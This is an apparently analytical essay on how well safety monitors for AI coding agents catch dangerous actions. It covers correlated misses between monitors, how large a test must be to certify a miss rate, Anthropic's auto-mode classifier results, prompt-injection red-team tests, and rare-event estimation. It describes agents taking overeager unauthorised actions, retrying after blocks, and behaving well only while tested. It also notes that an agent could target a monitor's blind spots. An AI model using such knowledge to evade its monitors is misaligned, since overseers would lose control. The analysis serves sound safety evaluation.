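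In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this happen with faults in unrelated parts of their programs. Their critics had not published the failure rates needed for a proper test. Knight and Leveson also noted that the critics' specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ.

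The best evidence on the dispute is a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also found that failures were not independent. According to Knight and Leveson, it used 20 programs and a development method close to the one their critics recommended, and one of those critics was on the team.

One of the critics' objections doesn't apply to monitors. They argued that a voting system fails only if the faulty programs give the same wrong answer, because otherwise the system can detect the disagreement. A monitor can be wrong about an attempt only by passing it, so two monitors that miss the same attempt always agree, even if they miss it for different reasons.

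In the experiment, a single program failed in about 700 of a million cases on average, while a majority vote of three did much better and failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one, as calculated from the published failure rates. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40. Results also varied widely, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

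### A person and a classifier

The best public data on AI safeguards missing the same dangerous action come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in which they approved or rejected an agent's commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

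Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two blocked. The remaining counts in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands, but they both missed 110 out of 1,053, or 10.4%. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught and only 5.2% of those it missed. The 5.2% comes from just six catches out of 116, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below the testers' overall rate of 13.6%.

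A joint miss rate close to the product of the separate rates doesn't show that a second monitor is worth having. Here the joint rate is 10.4% and the product is 9.5%, but the joint rate can't exceed the classifier's own 11.0%. It is more useful to compare how much each monitor adds to the other. Adding the classifier to a tester removes 88% of the tester's misses, while adding a tester to the classifier removes 5% of the classifier's.

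Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because both miss rates would have had to vary together. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that both missed could account for most of the difference.

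The testers probably did worse than users protecting their own work would, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, which suggests that they aren't very attentive either, although most of those requests are probably harmless.

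Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. That is a reason for caution about the study's design, since decisions such as which commands to include could widen or narrow the gap between people and the classifier. It matters less for the pattern of joint misses, which Anthropic did not discuss and which does not particularly favor its product.

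The 5.2% comes from testers who judged a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to finish another task. It concerns routine approval by users, which adds very little to a fairly good classifier. It should not be applied to trained reviewers who read a few flagged transcripts.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Most developers would add another language model as the second monitor, since people are slow and expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have revived interest in N-version programming because they make additional versions of a program cheap. But models trained on similar data may find the same things difficult.

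*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In another set of 349 models, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

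The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, size and basic design. A developer that chooses the two most accurate models available may therefore get two monitors with much the same weaknesses.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong together, which is the joint miss rate. A monitor usually chooses between only two verdicts, and in that case two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

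Another experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to monitoring because its models gave scores. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers measured how far each rating differed from a human one. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since a questionable human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

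Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models gave too much credit to those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happened because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a monitor might approve an agent's misjudgment because it would have made the same one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. Fifteen models answered the same 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Given the models' individual scores, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time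 on average.

Weak models contributed to the poor result, since the lowest score was 57.7% and every model had an equal vote. A vote among the best four might have done better. Adding monitors to a vote can likewise make the vote perform worse than its best member would alone.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is much more often than the group's vote was right. A student taking the test would need to know which model to believe to benefit from this. A developer using several monitors wouldn't, because they can investigate whenever any one of them raises a flag. But they would have many flags to investigate if monitors disagreed as often as these models, since some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions.

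### Which differences reduce joint misses

The evidence that a second monitor helps is strongest when it reads different information from the first. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic improved it. The main change gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is close to a test of two monitors with different inputs, but Anthropic also added rules about handling data, which may explain some of the improvement.

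The security-test incidents described earlier are consistent with this. The agent's written reasoning misled the monitor in the PyPI case but probably helped it in the internal research model's attack. Using one monitor that read the reasoning and one that did not would have covered both cases, a pattern that produces negative covariance. Two incidents are too few to establish how often this happens.

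Changing only the model has limits. Some of Manrique and colleagues' hardest questions referred to a government document that none of the models had received, and a sixteenth model without the document would have had the same problem.

Relying on differences in training has much less support. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points, so choosing a model from another company would remove only a small part of the overlap. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that the skill of the individual monitors determined how much an ensemble detected, while mixing model families brought no measurable benefit. In older work on software, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would probably do little to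 prevent correlated failures.

A second monitor that reads a different kind of evidence is promising in principle. If an agent's transcript contains no trace of an action, every monitor that reads only the transcript will miss it, so the difficulty θ is 100% for all of them. A monitor that reads network logs might catch it. Engineers apply the same idea when they fit aircraft with instruments that measure speed in physically different ways. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that although this protects against sensor failures, it does not guarantee that the programs interpreting the data will fail independently.

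Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how hard it can be to measure the benefit of such a combination. Auto mode adds two defenses, one that scans incoming material for planted instructions and one that checks the agent's actions. With both running, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without them, the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one success per 720 attempts. There were too few successful attacks to show how much either defense added or whether both would miss the same attacks.

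A developer can measure how much a second monitor adds by running it on the attempts that the first one missed, but a better first monitor leaves fewer missed attempts to test on. In a test with 1,000 attempts, a first monitor with a 10% miss rate leaves about 100 for the second, and one with a 1% miss rate leaves about ten. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the theoretical arguments for independence are too weak to substitute for experimental evidence.

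## What miss rate a test of a given size can certify

A shortage of test cases makes joint misses hard to measure, and it also limits what a developer can claim about a single monitor. A monitor that catches every attempt in a test may still miss one in a hundred later attempts. Whether the test rules that out depends mainly on how many attempts it included.

### The rule of three

A monitor with miss rate *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n* independent attempts in a test. With a 1% miss rate, it would catch every attempt in a 100-attempt test 37% of the time, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

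The 95% upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1 − exp(ln(0.05) / *n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because ln(0.05) is −2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table shows how many attempts a test needs to rule out a given miss rate, with no misses and with one.

| Miss rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no misses | With one miss |
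|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last row is a familiar problem in software testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure of three billion failure-free runs for a program that may fail at most once in a billion runs. A 99% bound needs only about 1.5 times as many runs, since it replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

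A test with 299 catches and no misses puts an upper bound on the miss rate but doesn't estimate it. The true rate could be 0.9% or one in a million, and the test can't distinguish between them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight widely used sets of test prompts for language models. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score rules out failure rates above 0.14%. Kaur argues that perfect scores are better evidence against fairly common failures than critics allow. A model that produced harmful output on 1% of prompts would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would do so 95% of the time, so a perfect score would be almost no evidence against failures that rare.

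### Tests with some misses

Most monitors miss something in a test of any size. The standard method for this case is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Suppose the monitor misses *x* of *n* attempts. The two ends of the 95% interval are the miss rates that satisfy

P(*x* or fewer misses) = 2.5% at the upper end

P(*x* or more misses) = 2.5% at the lower end

where both probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses among *n* independent attempts with the same miss rate. A developer who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% at that end. With no misses, that gives the rule of three.

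The method guarantees that, over many tests, at least 95% of its intervals contain the true miss rate, whatever that rate is and whatever the size of the test. The share is usually a little higher because the number of misses must be a whole number. The chance that one particular interval contains the true rate also depends on what the developer knew about the monitor beforehand.

The guarantee also requires the developer to fix the number of attempts in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated control systems, recommends adding test episodes only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort on hopeless systems. But a developer can't keep extending the test until the monitor passes. Suppose the developer runs 299 attempts to rule out a 1% miss rate, extends the test to 473 if there is one miss, and to 628 if there are two. Each test would be valid alone,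 but under this procedure a monitor that misses 1% of attempts would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Some bounds stay valid however often the developer checks the result, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses them, but they need somewhat more data.

### Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode

Anthropic tested auto mode's two-stage classifier on three sets of actions before releasing it. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage runs only on actions the first flagged. It reads the same input, reasons in writing and decides again. The rates below are per action. The intervals are calculated from the published rates, assuming the actions are independent.

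| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3%–0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8%–30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.3%–7.3% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

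The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52. The true rate on actions of this kind could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%, so anyone who uses 17% in a calculation should repeat it with both of those figures. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses, since three out of 52 is 5.8% and four is 7.7%, so it may be an average over several runs.

The set is small because each case requires an agent to try something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something had flagged it afterwards. About 220 cases would narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points on either side. A larger set collected in the same way would still leave out actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might well miss a larger share of those.

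Anthropic also used the 52 cases to develop the classifier, tuning the first stage on them and comparing versions that saw more or less of the agent's transcript. Choosing the version that does best on a test tends to make its result too favorable. For example, if a developer tried 20 versions of a monitor that each had a true miss rate of 1%, and gave each one 299 fresh attempts, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version caught every attempt. The interval of 8% to 30% does not account for this bias.

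In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The 17% miss rate is therefore probably an average of a low rate where the user clearly hasn't consented and a much higher one where something in the session looks like consent.

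### Repeated runs and the design effect

In the prompt-injection test described earlier, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded, but those 720 attacks came from 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. The company Trajectory Labs ran the test for Anthropic in July 2026, using scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have made the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data.

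If the 720 runs are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or 0.4%. But if the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, all ten runs of a scenario give the same result. The test then contains only 72 independent results, and the bound is 4.1%.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with the design effect. With *r* runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario,

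design effect = 1 + (*r* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs. Kaur warns that using this number in the rule of three is only a rough method, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. The table applies both methods to the Trajectory Labs test.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of runs | Upper bound from the design effect | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
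|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

A test in which no attack succeeds gives no information about the correlation, so the correlation has to be estimated from other data. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures how often 15 agents get the same result when they repeat a task. A rough conversion of its published scores gives correlations between about 0.55 and 0.8, which would put the bound for the Trajectory Labs test between about 1.5% and 3.5%. However, the tracker measures ordinary success and failure, and rare successful attacks might depend less on the scenario and more on chance.

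Different scenarios can also resemble each other, for example if they rely on the same trick, and then even 72 is too high. The problem is greatest when testers adapt as they go. As Kaur points out, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, basing each on the results of the last, has run only one trial.

The result also measures the agent and its safeguards together, and the agents rarely followed the planted instructions even without auto mode. The attacks then succeeded 0.09% of the time, which matches two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. At that rate, assuming independent runs, no attack would have succeeded on any of the three models about 14% of the time, even if the safeguards did nothing. The test is good evidence that these attacks rarely work on Claude with auto mode on, but weak evidence about the classifier's miss rate.

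An agent that falls for more attacks provides a better test of its monitor. Anthropic reports that the same scenarios succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on. Those rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes out of 720. If the reviewer's only effect was to block harmful actions, it missed about 31% of them. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

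### Several miss rates for one product

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from a test of ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to do routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling stale computing jobs. The user's goal was clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the targets, how many targets they covered, and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule used details such as the ticket number and the owner to determine which targets the user had authorized.

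The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of those touched an unauthorized target. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, or 81%. Those 115 include 51 file edits inside the project folder, which count as gaps in coverage here because the classifier doesn't check them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did check, a miss rate of 70%. It blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked, about 80 times its false-alarm rate on real traffic.

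In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, ran existing tests for monitors, and used attacks that it adapted as it went. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

The table lists these figures alongside the March results and the classifier's misses in the study with 1,053 paid testers. The intervals are calculated from the counts, except in the fourth row, where Ji and colleagues accounted for several actions coming from one prompt.

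| Test of auto mode | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8%–30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.3%–7.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, checked actions only | 64 of 91 | 70% | 60%–79% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 115 of 142 | 81% | 74%–87% |
| Apollo's attacks, before improvements | not published | 12% | unknown |
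| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | not published | 7% | unknown |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | 9%–13% |

Chance can't explain the spread, because several of the intervals are far apart. The spread probably comes mainly from how easy the harm is to recognize. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whoever ran them. In the ambiguous tasks, the same command was safe on one branch and harmful on another, depending on who owned the branch. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' results, so it often can't find out who the owner is. The ambiguous tasks therefore consist largely of the kind of case that caused most of the misses in March.

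The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the miss rate ranged from 53% for cancelling jobs to 93% for cleaning up stored files. File cleanup contributed 84 of the 142 unsafe actions. If all four types of task had counted equally, the overall rate would have been about 75% instead of 81%.

Differences in what counts as a miss explain more of the spread. The agents in that test often couldn't find the command they needed, so they edited the file that recorded which jobs or stored objects existed. Anthropic leaves such edits unchecked because users can review them later. Someone who accepts that reason would count none of the 51 edits as misses, but someone whose live system depends on such a file would count them all. Apollo Research raises a similar question about whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait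 until the agent runs or publishes it. A monitor that waits will score poorly on a test that requires it to act immediately.

The classifier also changed between these tests. The fall from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that it improved, because the two tests used different cases. Only Apollo's test ran an old and a new version on the same attacks, and neither company has published how many there were. A miss rate of 7% has an interval of about 3% to 14% when measured on 100 attacks, and 5.5% to 8.8% on 1,000.

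Anthropic had studied some of Apollo's attacks while improving the classifier, but this seems to have made little difference. If the old classifier also missed 12% of the attacks Anthropic had never seen, halving those misses and adding the 2% of previously caught attacks that the new one misses gives a new miss rate of 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%.

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for mistakes agents make in ordinary work. Its interval is wide, but it is the only figure based on what agents did unprompted in real sessions. A company whose agents manage shared infrastructure on vague instructions can expect a rate closer to that of the ambiguous tasks.

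### What a certificate assumes

A confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error. To apply it to a deployment, a developer also has to assume that the test attempts are representative of real ones, the labels are correct, the model and monitor don't change, and the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

If a monitor catches all 299 test attempts by overeager agents, the test rules out a miss rate above 1% for such attempts. But if prompt injections make up a tenth of real attempts and the monitor misses 55% of them, its overall miss rate is at least 5.5%. A longer test of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Kaur notes more generally that a perfect score on one mix of cases puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless we know something about how the two are related.

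Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This finding is limited because most real queries are harmless and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Developers of monitors also mostly have to invent their test cases, because real attempts are rare and often go unnoticed.

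New attacks can quickly make an old sample unrepresentative. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that a security researcher found an attack on auto mode that, by the researcher's account, worked 80% of the time. This was less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result of no successes in 720 runs.

Test attempts can also differ from real ones in what happens before and after them. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The session goes back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If every try had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying harmful actions would succeed before the third block 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Anthropic finds that agents usually turn to a safer approach after a block, so the 43% figure is a poor prediction for ordinary work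 and is more relevant to an agent that an attacker has taken over.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse this problem for tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. Testers often split such a task into steps and start the agent at each step several times. In one example, an agent fails all ten runs at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this result supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same result supports the claim for only ten tries. Both figures assume the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check this.

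**Correct labels.** Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to judge which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the 81% miss rate only to 79.6%. Labeling errors matter much more when the rate to be certified is tiny. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test with three million attempts contains about 3,000 wrong labels, while a monitor with a miss rate of one in a million would miss about three attempts. Harmless episodes mislabeled as attempts are counted as misses when the monitor rightly passes them, and real misses mislabeled as harmless are not counted.

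**An unchanged model and monitor.** The Trajectory Labs test used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, already describes version 2.1.283. Even an update that improves a monitor overall can make it miss some attempts it used to catch, as happened in Apollo Research's test. Strictly, each update would require a new test. Apollo expects to test monitors again when developers release new versions or when the risk from the models rises.

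Because updates are frequent, a developer can't wait for real attempts to accumulate. At ten attempts a day, it would take a month to collect 299 and about 820 years to collect three million.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an attacker who can influence an AI system but does nothing until it has passed its test, so the tester sees exactly what a safe system would produce. Singh proves that no statistical test, however long or strict, can limit the harm that follows if safe systems usually pass and nobody checks the system again. The attacker in this proof is outside the system, but the same reasoning would apply to a model that could recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

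A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing the monitor on fixed transcripts, because the agent then can't behave well just for the test. Anthropic's tests on 52 real actions and 1,000 synthetic ones are of this type. But the transcripts need to resemble what the agent would really do. If an agent knew which kinds of attempt the monitor misses most often, it could choose those, and the average miss rate on the test transcripts would be far too low.

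### Test sizes and the required miss rate

None of these tests comes close to certifying the one-in-a-million miss rate that the strictest earlier example required. Even if the classifier had blocked all 1,053 of the testers' dangerous commands, the bound on its miss rate would have been about 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times the required rate.

The size of the test that a developer needs follows from two earlier formulas. Let *A* be the expected number of attempts a year and *p* the acceptable chance of any miss in a year. The required miss rate is about *p*/*A*, and the rule of three then gives

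*n* ≈ 3*A*/*p*

If *p* is 1%, the test needs about 300 times as many attempts as the agents make in a year, and the monitor has to catch every attempt in the test. A developer that expects 10,000 attempts a year needs about three million test attempts. One that expects a single attempt a year needs about 300, which is feasible, but it would also need good evidence that attempts are so rare.

Three million attempts may be affordable. Ji and colleagues spent $16.09 and about six hours on the runs that produced their 142 unsafe actions. At that price per action, three million would cost about $340,000, not counting labeling. Three billion would cost about $340 million, which the largest companies could afford.

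The difficulty is making the attempts different enough. Running the same 128 prompts more than 20,000 times each would produce three million unsafe actions, but if the outcome depended mostly on the prompt, the test would provide little more information than the original 128. Ji and colleagues built their prompts by combining a few phrases, so more combinations would add little variety. A developer would need about three million unrelated situations, in the same proportions as in actual use, and a reliable judgment on each.

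Much smaller tests can support the repeated-attempts argument, where the monitor has to catch only one of many similar attempts. That argument depends on the share of attempts that fall into a blind spot. If a developer draws 299 kinds of attempt at random, weighted by how often agents would make them, and the monitor catches at least one example of each, the developer can rule out a blind spot covering more than 1% of attempts. Ruling out one that covers more than 10% takes only 29 kinds. A developer can write 29 test cases in a day, but they won't be a random sample of its agents' attempts if the agents haven't made those attempts yet.

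## Estimating events too rare to sample directly

Few developers can write three million unrelated test cases, but a developer can still learn more from each test than whether the monitor failed. An attempt that the monitor catches by a wide margin is less worrying than one it almost misses, even though both count equally as catches. Several methods use information like this margin to estimate probabilities much smaller than one divided by the number of tests.

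An event can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because an AI model seldom produces it even on inputs that can trigger it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sorts recent methods by which of these causes they address. Both are present in a deployment, so a method that handles only one solves only part of the problem.

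The experiments described here measure how often a model does something, such as writing a harmful answer, not how often a monitor misses it. Whether the methods would also work for monitors depends on how each method calculates its estimate.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how a model will behave on many more queries. The method has five steps:

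1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behavior. If 3 of 1,000 responses to a query contain dangerous instructions, *p* is about 0.3%.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries score at least as high as each. In a test with 1,000 queries, this is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth.
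4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = *v* − *u*ψ, where *u* and *v* are the numbers that define the line.
5. Extend the line. The highest score among *n* queries should be close to the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives ψ = (*v* + ln *n*)/*u*, and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns this score back into a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line nearly straight.

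The next table shows a forecast with invented numbers. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the other rows extend the line through them.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

This test would almost certainly have shown no failures with one response per query. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behavior about once in 60 responses.

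The fitted line also gives the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment shows the behavior. The calculation uses the single-miss formula from earlier, but with a separate probability for each query.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models by generating 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

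A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some errors were much larger. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating responses. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the method predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%, and it was right 75% of the time.

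The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they didn't check this because measuring the true values would cost too much. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, which a developer can't do if users or attackers change their behavior after release.

### Kinds of failure absent from the test

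The forecast depends on the ten highest test scores being a good guide to the highest deployment scores. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed what happens when they aren't and split the forecast's error into three main parts.

The first part of the error is noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 value. The true rarity of that score varies from test to test, and when averaged on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, it is rarer than one in 1,001. The second part of the error appears when the true relationship is curved instead of straight, and it can make the forecast too high or too low.

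The third part appears when the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of input. The line then reflects only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. A test with 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

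An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, emphasized that the forecast is typically too high, which is the safer direction. The later version warns against treating this as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the test and the model. It also adds evidence from real user prompts labeled toxic in the dataset's moderation records. For all eleven language models tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246.

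Those factors come from tests with only 44 prompts, and an offensive first word is a minor harm. Forecasts for some other measures, such as reply length, tended to be too high. Because the direction of the error depends on what the developer measures, no single correction works for every forecast.

A better forecasting formula can't make up for kinds of input that are missing from the sample. When a model's behavior on common inputs is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones, no calculation based on the common inputs can predict the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

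The proposed solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, but the training set included the optimized attacks. A developer who doesn't know about a kind of failure can't include it in training.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deals with the other cause of rarity, where the input is known but the model seldom produces the event. The developer builds a version of the model, called the proposal, that produces the event much more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

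Let *p*(*x*) be the original model's probability of producing response *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the proposal's. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the response contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the event under the original model is a sum over all possible responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by *g*(*x*) doesn't change it:

P(event) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *I*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*)

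The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The developer can therefore sample many responses from the proposal, give each one that contains the event a weight of *p*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) and every other one a weight of zero, and average the weights. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every response that contains the event.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in ten out of every million runs of a task. In one of those ten it types a delete command, and in the other nine it runs a script that deletes the database. A developer who ran the agent 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no deletion.

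Now suppose the developer has a proposal that types the command in 5% of runs and runs the script in 45%. The two weights are

command: 0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002

script: 0.000009 / 0.45 = 0.00002

In 1,000 runs, the proposal deletes the database about 500 times. The estimate is therefore 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate.

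With a language model, the developer can calculate the weights exactly, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To do this, the developer normally needs access to the models' internals, or at least to their token probabilities.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by steering. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless examples, and added that difference to its activity while it generated text. They kept the proposal close to the original model, for example by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens.

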